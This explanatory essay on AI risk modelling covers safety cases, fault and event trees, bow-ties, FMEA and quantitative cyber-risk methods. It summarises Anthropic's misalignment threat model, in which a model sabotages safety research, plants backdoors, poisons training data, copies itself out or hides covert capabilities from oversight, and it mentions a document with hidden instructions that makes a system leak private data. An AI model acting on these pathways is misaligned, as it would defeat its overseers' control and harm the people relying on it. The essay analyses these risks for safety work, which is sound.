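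### How much of the threat modelling is public?

If thresholds rest on threat models, outsiders need to see those models to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that published scenarios usually dealt with one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, and left out some of the steps from hazard to harm. The companies' frameworks mostly give the thresholds without the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's weapons thresholds, for example, describe who the attackers are and what help they need, but not how likely they are to obtain materials, avoid the police or release an agent successfully.

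Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and its chapter on misalignment describes specific pathways to harm and assesses the risk from each. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because they contain a lot of information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic has explained separately that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous biological tasks as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological weapons programmes. This helps explain why its safeguards may also block legitimate scientists.

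The most detailed pathways for weapons will probably stay private. Under its policy, Anthropic will identify the most worrying pathways for new types of weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. It can also remove material from public reports to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, but it must disclose any removals. At least 200 employees receive the full text of each report.

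Outside review partly makes up for this secrecy. METR saw a private version of the August report and other unpublished data, and was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important from METR's review. But the policy requires such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, using the research threshold that it has found difficult to apply.

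AI companies have good reasons to keep secret any laboratory details that would help someone make a weapon, but those reasons apply less to other parts of a threat model. A company could publish rough figures for the number of attackers it expects, the share of dangerous requests its classifiers catch, and the range of probabilities for each step. Readers could then see whether a threshold depends on the AI model's limited abilities, on the safeguards, or on an assumption that very few people will attempt an attack.

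## Is a safety case a causal model of risk?

After adding safeguards to a model, a company still has to show that they are enough, and it can do this with a safety case. OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, and it also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Anthropic has published arguments of this kind since 2025.

A safety case gives reasons to believe that a system is safe. It isn't itself a causal model, which describes how harm would come about, but it can contain one and often needs to.

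### The parts of a safety case

The main claim of a safety case is usually too broad to test, so the case divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to each smaller claim, and from the smaller claims together to the main one. A defeater is a condition that would invalidate the argument if true.

Here is a short safety case for the skin-cancer system, with invented figures.

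| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The system is safe enough to help this hospital's doctors examine adults with a suspicious lesion |
| Claim 1 | The system misses few cancers on light skin |
| Evidence for claim 1 | It missed 4% in a test on images with known diagnoses |
| Claim 2 | A second doctor catches most of the cancers that the system misses on dark skin |
| Evidence for claim 2 | The system missed 11% in the same test, and second doctors caught 80% of its misses in a six-month trial |
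| Argument | The second doctor cuts the misses on dark skin from 11% to 2.2%, and both groups then do better than with the hospital's doctors alone, who miss 6% |
| Defeater | The second doctors knew that researchers were watching, and will check less carefully in ordinary work |

If the defeater is true, claim 2 loses its support even though the trial's result was accurate. Spot checks of the doctors' ordinary work could address the defeater, or claim 2 could be weakened.

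A causal pathway model of the same system would start with the shortage of dark skin in the training images. The system then labels a cancer harmless, the second doctor agrees, treatment starts late and the patient dies. Each event helps cause the next. The links in the safety case run from a claim to its support, and each link means that the support is a reason to believe the claim.

The trial is essential to the safety case but is not part of the pathway, because it neither causes nor prevents a late diagnosis. The second doctor is part of both, as a barrier in the pathway and as the subject of a claim in the safety case. Swapping claims 1 and 2 would not change the safety case, but the order of the pathway matters because a second doctor can't agree with a label before the system produces it.

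### How Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is low

Anthropic's first attempt at a misalignment safety case was a report on Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages, with nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) arranged much of its material by type of evidence, such as experience with earlier models. The August 2026 Risk Report organised the argument around eight numbered claims.

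The argument begins with a threat model. An AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups in pairs:

- The model holds back effort on safety research generally, or sabotages particular projects.
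- It helps future misaligned models by hiding back doors in code, or by poisoning their training data.
- It copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running unnoticed inside Anthropic.
- It undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. One part comes from natural misalignment that acts through the eight pathways. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, covers natural misalignment that acts in other ways. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

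For the eight pathways, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. It has reason to think that the "known" kind exists. Unknown "pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The expected harm from each kind is the product of three factors:

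Expected harm = probability that it is present × expected harm if it is present × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

The LessWrong post matches Anthropic's claims to the factors roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it is present | Expected harm if present | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
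| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, taking presence and harm together (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", isn't in the table, but most of the table depends on it. Covert capabilities here means the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. Much of the later argument relies on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it, which works only if the models are bad at hiding it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

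From these claims Anthropic concludes that the risk through the eight pathways is "very low". But it rates the overall risk as "low", one step higher than in February, because it has become less certain, though it says its arguments probably still support "very low". Mowshowitz objects that the total can't be "very low" if Claim 8 is only "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic would have had trouble overlooking this if it had estimated the risks numerically.

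### Which parts of Anthropic's argument are causal?

The threat model and the eight pathways are causal, though brief. Anthropic lists the pathways in less than a page and assesses them one by one in about two pages, whereas the eight claims take up nearly forty. The three factors also follow a rough causal order, from a flaw in the model, to harm, to the safeguards that might prevent that harm. But they cover all eight pathways together, so the table doesn't show whether a model is more likely to poison training data or to mislead a government.

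The most detailed sequence of events is in Claim 5's discussion of harm that Anthropic could still reverse. According to the LessWrong post's summary, a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of these attempts would probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm. An analyst could put these four steps directly into an event tree.

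Doing so would reveal a problem with the verbal probabilities. If "likely" means 80% at each step, given the steps before it, all four happen only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Yet Anthropic concludes that it is "likely" to prevent the harm. For the conclusion to reach 80%, each step would need a probability of about 95%. Anthropic may well have such figures in mind, and it might prevent some harm in other ways, but readers can't tell from the word "likely" whether the conclusion follows.

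Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, is almost entirely argumentative. Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

- Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no sign of such misalignment.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see.
- The training of the current models probably didn't produce misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment.
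- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, found none.

None of these is an event on the way to a catastrophe. They are reasons for giving the first event a low probability.

Claim 7 is that the causal model's eight pathways are enough. Anthropic also lists limitations that work as defeaters. For example, models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or might more often recognise that they are being tested. Either would weaken several claims at once.

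### Objections to relying on safety cases

Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace risk modelling, because it isn't meant to build a comprehensive set of scenarios or estimate how likely and severe each one is. A safety case needs only enough scenarios to support its claim.

This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's report, which lists pathways and gives at least a verbal estimate of the risk. The report also includes a term for harm outside the list, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios. But the evidence that this term is small is weak. The LessWrong post describes that evidence as essentially Anthropic's best effort to think of other pathways.

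Mowshowitz gives an example of what the list could miss. The threat model concerns harm that a model does on purpose, but Mowshowitz considers most of the damage in recent failures at OpenAI incidental. Those failures led to the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, and the damage included the corruption of OpenAI's own training pipeline. Mowshowitz also argues that showing how Anthropic would handle eight dangers it had already thought of is little evidence that it is ready for a ninth.

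Touzet and colleagues also object that a safety case can substitute a testable claim for an untestable one. No developer can test before release whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so developers test whether it fails particular tasks instead. Even excellent evidence that it fails those tasks may be weak evidence that it will not contribute to a catastrophe. Some substitution of this kind is unavoidable, and risk models that use test scores as inputs do it too. But a pathway in a risk model at least shows what lies between the test and the harm, such as the number of attackers and the defences they would face.

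The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, a criticism that Touzet and colleagues take up. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways a system could be dangerous. This criticism is especially strong when the people making the case work for a company that wants to release the product.

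Defeaters are one remedy, because they require authors to write down what would prove them wrong. Outside critics are another. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) went to an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and to METR, and both could read the passages Anthropic removed from the public version. The August report includes a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that models might do well on the alignment assessment because their training had in effect prepared them for it.

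METR also reviewed the August argument, but with less access than it had for its review of automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Such reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they see only the evidence the company selected, and confirmation bias affects that selection.

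### What can a safety case include that a risk model can't?

The best defence of safety cases is that they can use risk models as evidence, so nobody has to choose between the two methods. Touzet and colleagues themselves want risk models to feed into safety cases. The hospital could build its pathway model, estimate that the system would reduce late diagnoses from ten a year to four, and cite that estimate in support of the safety case's main claim.

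The safety case would then have to show that the estimate is credible. That depends on who supplied the probabilities, how accurate their past estimates have been, and whether the analysts included patients who never come back for a second appointment. These facts aren't events in the pathway, so a risk model has no natural place for them, but a decision to use the system depends on them. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models are evidence of this sort. They show something about how visible misalignment would be, even though nobody released the models and the experiments are not a step towards any harm.

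This defence works best when the risk model is substantial. The causal model in Anthropic's report has little detail, so the argument depends mostly on the claims. A fuller account of even one pathway, such as training-data poisoning, would let readers check whether the general claims hold at each step.

### Why confidence falls as the claims multiply

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and each is 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Each claim can therefore seem convincing even though there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is false.

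Each extra claim that has to be true in a safety case makes the conclusion of safety less certain. Multiplication has the opposite effect in a pathway model, where each extra event needed for a disaster makes the disaster less likely.

The 60% figure assumes that the ten claims fail independently. If they can only fail together, the chance that all are true is 95%. If no two can fail at once, their 5% chances of failure add up, and the chance that all are true is 50%. Some claims are also supported by alternative reasons. Claim 3 has four, and if any one of them would be enough, four independent reasons that were each only 60% reliable would give 97% confidence (1 − 0.4⁴). But the argument from earlier models assumes that those models couldn't hide their misalignment, which leads back to Claim 1. Reasons that share an assumption can fail together, so four of them may give little more confidence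 than one.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 40% chance that the argument is wrong isn't a 40% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is right and 2% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2%, or 0.86%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is this kind of adjustment, but without figures readers can't tell whether one step was enough.

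## How is a path from hazard to harm traced?

Anthropic's argument would be easier to check if it set out even one pathway event by event. Engineers have several standard methods for this, which differ mainly in where the analyst begins.

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft medication orders from doctors' notes. A pharmacist checks each draft, and then the ordering software sounds an alarm if the dose is unusually high. The hospital wants to know how a patient could receive ten times the intended dose, for example because the assistant overlooked the decimal point in 1.0 mg and wrote 10 mg.

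### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, or "top event", and works back to its causes. For example, the analyst asks what would have to happen for a patient to receive a tenfold overdose, asks the same about each answer, and stops at causes simple enough to estimate or prevent. "Gates" join the causes; an AND gate means that all of them must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

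- Patient receives a tenfold overdose (AND)
  - The assistant drafts a tenfold dose: 0.001
  - The pharmacist misses it: 0.05
  - The dose alarm doesn't stop it (OR)
    - The alarm is off: 0.02
    - Staff override the alarm: 0.08

The first figure means that one draft in 1,000 has the error. Each of the other figures is the chance that one check fails when there is an error to catch, and the last applies only when the alarm is on.

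A cut set is a combination of causes that is enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if the event would no longer follow after removing any one of them. Multiplying out the tree gives the minimal cut sets:

Overdose = draft AND miss AND (off OR override)
= (draft AND miss AND off) OR (draft AND miss AND override)

So there are two minimal cut sets. In one, the assistant drafts the wrong dose, the pharmacist misses it and the alarm is off. In the other, the assistant and pharmacist make the same mistakes and staff override the alarm. Both sets contain three causes, so no single failure can lead to an overdose, whereas a cut set with only one cause would be much more worrying.

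To find the probability, the analyst starts with the OR gate. The alarm fails if it is off, or if it is on and staff override it:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.0984

The AND gate then multiplies the three failures:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.0984 = 0.00000492

That is about 4.9 overdoses per million orders. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, which may be too optimistic, because a busy night may both tire the pharmacist and lead ward staff to ignore alarms.

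Of the 4.9 overdoses, 1.0 comes from the cut set with the alarm off and 3.9 from the one with the override. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets this way to choose which causes to quantify and fix first.

Choosing the gates is harder when the top event is political. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign, in which an election is destabilised if AI makes convincing fakes AND human overseers fail to detect them, OR AI directs the material to persuadable voters, OR recommendation algorithms amplify it. Read literally, this means that amplification alone is enough to destabilise an election, which is surely not what they mean. Although it is only a sketch, it illustrates an advantage of fault trees, because a list of "contributing factors" could contain the same four items without anyone noticing the problem.

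### Event trees

An event tree works forward from an "initiating event". At each branch, a barrier or response either succeeds or fails.

The initiating event here is the overdose. Suppose nurses notice it in time in 75% of cases and treat the patient successfully. In the remaining cases, 40% of patients suffer serious harm and the rest recover. The table shows the three outcomes for a hospital that handles a million orders a year.

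| Do nurses notice in time? | Does the patient suffer serious harm? | Share of overdoses | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 75% | 3.7 |
| No | No | 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% | 0.5 |

The hospital should therefore expect about one serious case every two years.

The analyst could also start the tree earlier, with the 1,000 wrong drafts the assistant produces each year. The pharmacists catch 950 of them, the alarm stops about 45 of the remaining 50, and about five reach a patient. The result is the same, but this version shows how many wrong drafts each barrier stops. Pharmacists prevent far more overdoses than the alarm does because they check first.

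Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree. The event tree gives the sequence, and a small fault tree supplies the probability at a branch, as the OR gate does for the alarm. Jackson and colleagues describe the 1975 reactor study as the first large-scale use of both. In a nuclear plant, the initiating event might be a loss of coolant, the branches represent the safety systems that should respond, and one outcome is damage to the reactor core.

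### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram has a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right, joined at the event they share. Analysts mark barriers on the left that prevent the event and barriers on the right that limit the damage.

| Position | What happens | Barrier that could stop it going further | Chance that the barrier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The assistant drafts a tenfold dose | The pharmacist's check | 5% |
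| Left | The pharmacist approves the draft | The dose alarm | 9.84% |
| Centre | The patient receives the overdose | Observation and treatment by nurses | 25% |
| Right | Nobody notices in time | None | – |
| Right | The patient suffers serious harm | None | – |

The hospital has two barriers before the overdose and only one after it. If closer observation halved the share of overdoses that nurses miss, it would halve serious harm, although the same number of patients would receive an overdose. Closer observation would also help patients whose overdose was unrelated to the assistant, such as those whose doctor wrote the wrong dose.

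Touzet and colleagues outline a bow-tie with loss of control over a powerful AI agent at the centre. The left side shows causes such as rapid self-improvement, with barriers that include adversarial testing and limits on computing power. The right side shows an international shutdown plan, human oversight and a prepared response to incidents. The evidence for these barriers is much weaker than for those in the hospital's bow-tie, because a hospital can plant errors in test orders and count how many the pharmacists miss, while nobody has a record of how often international shutdowns of an AI system succeed.

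### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system instead of a particular accident. The analyst takes each part in turn and asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect. An extended version, FMECA, also ranks the failures by "criticality". A common way to do this is to score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number".

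| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Drafts a tenfold dose | Overdose, unless someone stops it | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Assistant | Puts the order on the wrong patient's record | The wrong patient gets the drug | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| Dose alarm | Staff override a valid warning | A high dose goes through | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |
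| Dose alarm | Stays off after a software update | A high dose goes through | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |

The second row is the best argument for the method. An analyst who worked back from a tenfold overdose would never find this failure, and the alarm wouldn't catch it, because the dose is normal.

However, FMEA considers failures one at a time, and an alarm that is off harms nobody unless there is also a wrong dose. The priority numbers can also mislead, because they rank the alarm being off above overrides, although overrides account for nearly four times as many overdoses in the fault tree. One reason is that the occurrence scores, 5 and 6, differ by only one point while the probabilities differ fourfold. Another is that the priority numbers may count difficulty of detection twice. If the alarm is off 2% of the time because outages last until somebody spots them, the 2% already reflects how hard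 they are to detect.

### What a path records that a score doesn't

A second hospital could have no pharmacist's check and no alarm, but an assistant so accurate that it drafts a tenfold dose in only 4.9 of every million orders. The two hospitals would have the same rate of overdoses, so they would get the same score on a risk matrix, and both would fall under failures of AI systems in a taxonomy.

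Now suppose both hospitals install an update that makes one draft in 100 wrong. The first hospital's rate rises to about 49 overdoses in a million orders, and the second's rises to 10,000. The barriers account for the difference, and neither the score nor the category contains information about them.

A path also records which causes must occur together. A taxonomy would list the assistant's error and the pharmacist's excessive trust in the assistant separately, but in the fault tree neither leads to an overdose without the other.

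An event tree specifies which cause comes first, but an ordinary AND gate doesn't. If the hospital moved the alarm ahead of the pharmacist's check, multiplying the same figures would give the same answer. But a pharmacist who had just seen a warning would probably look harder at the dose, so the analyst would need a new figure for the pharmacist.

The hospital can use the fault tree to compare places to intervene. Each row of this table changes only one thing in the original tree.

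| Change | Overdoses in a million orders |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 |
| The alarm is never off | 4.0 |
| Pharmacists miss half as many errors | 2.5 |
| Nobody can override the alarm | 1.0 |

Some patients need an unusually high dose, so the hospital can't ban overrides. It could require a second person to confirm each one. Judging by the table, that is probably worth trying before spending money on a more reliable alarm.

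### An early fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree can be useful without any numbers. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. They considered only an AI that reaches this level by repeatedly improving itself, starting from a "seed" that humans build. Six conditions must all hold:

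- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Humans build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Because an AND gate joins the conditions, preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum mark where people could intervene. For example, review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone builds a seed AI, and funding for safety research could make unsafe goals less likely. They also include "other" branches for designs and failures that nobody has thought of.

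In two places, Barrett and Baum didn't know which gate to draw, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these gates concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves. If any one kind is enough for safety, the built-in protection fails only when all four fail (AND), but if all four are necessary, it fails when any one does (OR).

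Suppose each kind has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. The protection then has a 0.8% chance of failing in the first case (0.3⁴) and a 76% chance in the second (1 − 0.7⁴). Better estimates for the individual measures would do little to resolve a difference that large. Barrett and Baum were probably right to leave out the numbers and present the choice of gate as a question for research.

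### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

The most developed attempt to adapt these methods to AI in general is Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the older methods need changing. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network, and its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it.

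So the framework replaces the list of parts with a list of 61 "aspects", which are characteristics of the system and its surroundings. The aspects fall into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Number of aspects | An aspect of the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | 32 | Using other software, such as the ordering system |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 5 | Life sciences, including the effects of drugs |
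| Affordances | What the system's setting allows it to do | 6 | The tools and records it has access to |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs | 18 | Patients' bodies |

The two more detailed levels below the aspects are clusters of hazards and individual hazards, which assessors fill in for the system they are studying. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* presents the upper levels, with examples for the lower ones to follow.

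To find hazards, assessors go through the aspects using three techniques. In "bottleneck analysis", they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed. For example, they might imagine the hospital letting the assistant send orders without waiting for a pharmacist. The assistant's accuracy would not change, but the overdose rate would rise from 4.9 to about 98 in a million.

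Assessors also look for hazards from both competence and incompetence. An incompetence hazard is a failure to do something that people want, such as copying a dose correctly. A competence hazard is success at something they don't want, as when a thief gets the assistant to write convincing orders for opioids. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence hazards to cause the greater harms, and warn that the worst cases may combine the two, for example in a system that is excellent at carrying out a plan but poor at foreseeing its side effects. Looking for both kinds covers the gaps in capability thresholds and in accuracy tests, which mostly miss competence hazards.

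The third technique is to look for aspects that are more dangerous together. Skilled reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could enable an attack that no two of them would. Checking every combination could take a very long time, since 61 aspects make 1,830 pairs. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known or imagined threats instead of trying every possibility.

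A path in the framework has six elements. The table shows them for the overdose and for one of the paper's own examples, in which an attacker corrupts an AI system's store of documents.

| Element | Corrupted document | Overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its store | The assistant can use the ordering software |
| First hazard | An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions | The assistant drafts a tenfold dose |
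| Intermediate steps | The system processes and stores the document | The pharmacist approves the dose and the alarm doesn't stop it |
| Propagation | The system retrieves the instructions during routine work | Rare errors add up over a million orders |
| Final hazard | It sends private data to an outsider | The patient receives the overdose |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security | People's bodies |

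Assessors trace paths in both directions. They might work forward, for instance with event trees, from advanced reasoning to a software attack and then to a power cut. They might also work backward with fault trees, asking what mass manipulation of the public would require, such as a detailed understanding of human psychology. A path found in only one direction suggests that the other search missed something.

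The framework has 26 **propagation operators**, which are mechanisms by which a risk spreads, grows or changes along the path. "Accrual" means that an event with a low probability in the short term becomes likely over time, as the overdose does. "Correlation" covers harm from many users relying on the same system. If 200 hospitals use the same assistant, one faulty update could show wrong doses to all their pharmacists on the same day. "Entrainment" means that people come to depend on the system.

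The operators are good prompts, because an assessor who considered only one hospital could easily have overlooked the faulty update. But they are less precise than gates. "Malfunction" describes how a path starts and "economic effect" describes how one ends, so neither is really a way for risk to spread. Operators also lack the rule for combining probabilities that an AND gate has, so assessors usually have to judge an operator's effect themselves.

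**Rating severity and likelihood.** Assessors then assign each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band. The severity bands cover deaths, money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage, but deaths alone give a good idea of the scale.

| Severity level | Name | Deaths | One of the reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
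| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The likelihood scale has nine levels. Level 8 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and each level down to level 1 is ten times less likely than the one above. Level 0 is for events that are practically impossible. Each probability applies to the whole assessment period, such as one year. Assessors split a scenario into steps and estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. For example, a test in which 30% of attempts got past a safety filter is evidence for the likelihood of one step. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands to exact figures because nobody has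 enough data on unprecedented events to justify exact ones.

A grid converts the likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose every serious harm from an overdose is a death. With an average of 0.49 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is about 39%. That is likelihood level 8 and severity level 1, which the grid converts to risk level 4. If the hospital found a way to end overrides, the average would fall to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%, just inside likelihood level 7, but the risk level would still be 4.

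The hospital would have removed four-fifths of the risk without changing its rating. Ordinary risk matrices have the same defect, and careful analysis beforehand doesn't fix it. The framework does at least require assessors to record the path, their assumptions and their reasons next to each rating.

**The report card** gives the highest risk level in each of ten groups of aspects, and the highest overall. Separate columns show results from the basic analysis and from the optional work on propagation and combined aspects. The card also sorts the scenarios into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of governance. It comes with a grid that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, and a log of the scenarios and the reasons for their ratings.

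Reporting the highest level stops a serious danger from disappearing into an average. However, examining more scenarios can raise the result but never lower it. If one team examines ten scenarios for a model and another examines 200 for a rival, the second model may look worse only because its assessors were more thorough. When the members of a team still disagree after discussion, the framework takes their highest estimate, which can also raise the result. Each assessment has a code for its depth, chosen from eleven settings, and readers should check that the codes match before comparing two report cards.

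### Has anyone tested the framework?

Wisakanto and colleagues' evidence is feedback from experts in risk assessment and high-risk fields, who reviewed drafts. They report no trial results. The reviewers liked that the method divides scenarios into steps, records uncertainty in writing and traces paths in both directions. They also asked for practice exercises to calibrate assessors and more guidance on particular aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues say the assessment workbook is in initial user testing, and they promise case studies. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* lists the workbook as an alpha version from November 2024.

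Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of Jackson's co-authors, so this isn't an independent opinion. Wisakanto and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on subjective judgement and may not be fully reproducible, that assessors can fixate on the examples provided, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

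That preference is reasonable for a first search, when the greatest danger is missing a whole class of harm. A trial could help settle whether the answers are good enough to support a decision about releasing a model. Several teams could assess the same system separately and compare the paths they found as well as the levels they assigned, since two teams might both assign level 5 because of completely different events.

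## How are probabilities and losses attached to the path?

The hospital in the medication example could count how many wrong doses its pharmacists miss. Analysts of AI misuse seldom have such counts, because criminals don't report their failures and some of the AI systems that worry people most don't exist yet. Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI deals with this by using broad bands. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, instead estimates a figure and a range for each step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method:

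1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, of what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a total, with its uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They expect it to suit weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well, but make no such claim about bias or lost jobs.

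### How small increases multiply

Suppose criminal groups break into companies' networks and demand money. SaferAI's method multiplies four factors to get the expected yearly loss.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 | 20% |
| Attempts by each group in a year | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Loss from each success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 10% |
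| Expected loss in a year | $40 million | $118.8 million | 197% |

The total nearly triples (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 2.97), although no single factor rises by more than 50%. Someone who tested only how much AI improves the attackers' chance of success would find a 50% increase and miss the increases in the other three factors.

### Choosing the scenarios and the steps

Analysts begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, five levels of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable states), 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven kinds of attack make 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. Murray and colleagues drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour those with a long history. They also look for scenarios in which AI could make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or enable a new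 kind of attack.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method and arrived at nine scenarios by grouping similar sectors, removing near-duplicates and consulting four cybersecurity experts. They also left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. That is sensible in a study of AI's effects, but it means the nine scenarios are not a fair sample of cybercrime. Any finding that AI raises the risk in most of them is partly a result of the selection.

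Next, the analysts split the chance of success into steps, working backwards much as in a fault tree. In the extortion example, suppose a group must get into the network (10%), then reach data the company can't do without (50%), and persuade the company to pay (40%). Each figure assumes success in the steps before it, so the overall chance is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2%. If AI raises the first figure to 12% and the third to 50%, the overall chance becomes 3%.

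Analysts have to judge how finely to split the path into steps. Narrow steps are easier for an expert to estimate and easier to match with a test of an AI model. But a long list of steps can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question, and two experts may imagine different routes through the same steps. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate every step, but stop earlier if good data already exist for a step as a whole.

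The steps in the cyber models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour with 14 broad objectives. Murray and colleagues include an objective only if failing at it would defeat the attack, and they try not to count the same failure twice. For example, a group that doesn't finish its preparations never attacks, so that failure already lowers the number of attempts. They therefore sometimes set the chance of successful preparation at 100%.

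When attackers have more than one way to complete a step, the analysts use an OR gate if the attackers can try every way, and a "CHOICE" gate if trying one rules out the others. Suppose one method works 30% of the time and another, independently, 20%. The OR gate gives a 44% chance of completing the step (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), while the CHOICE gate gives at most 30%.

### The baseline, and a test with false figures

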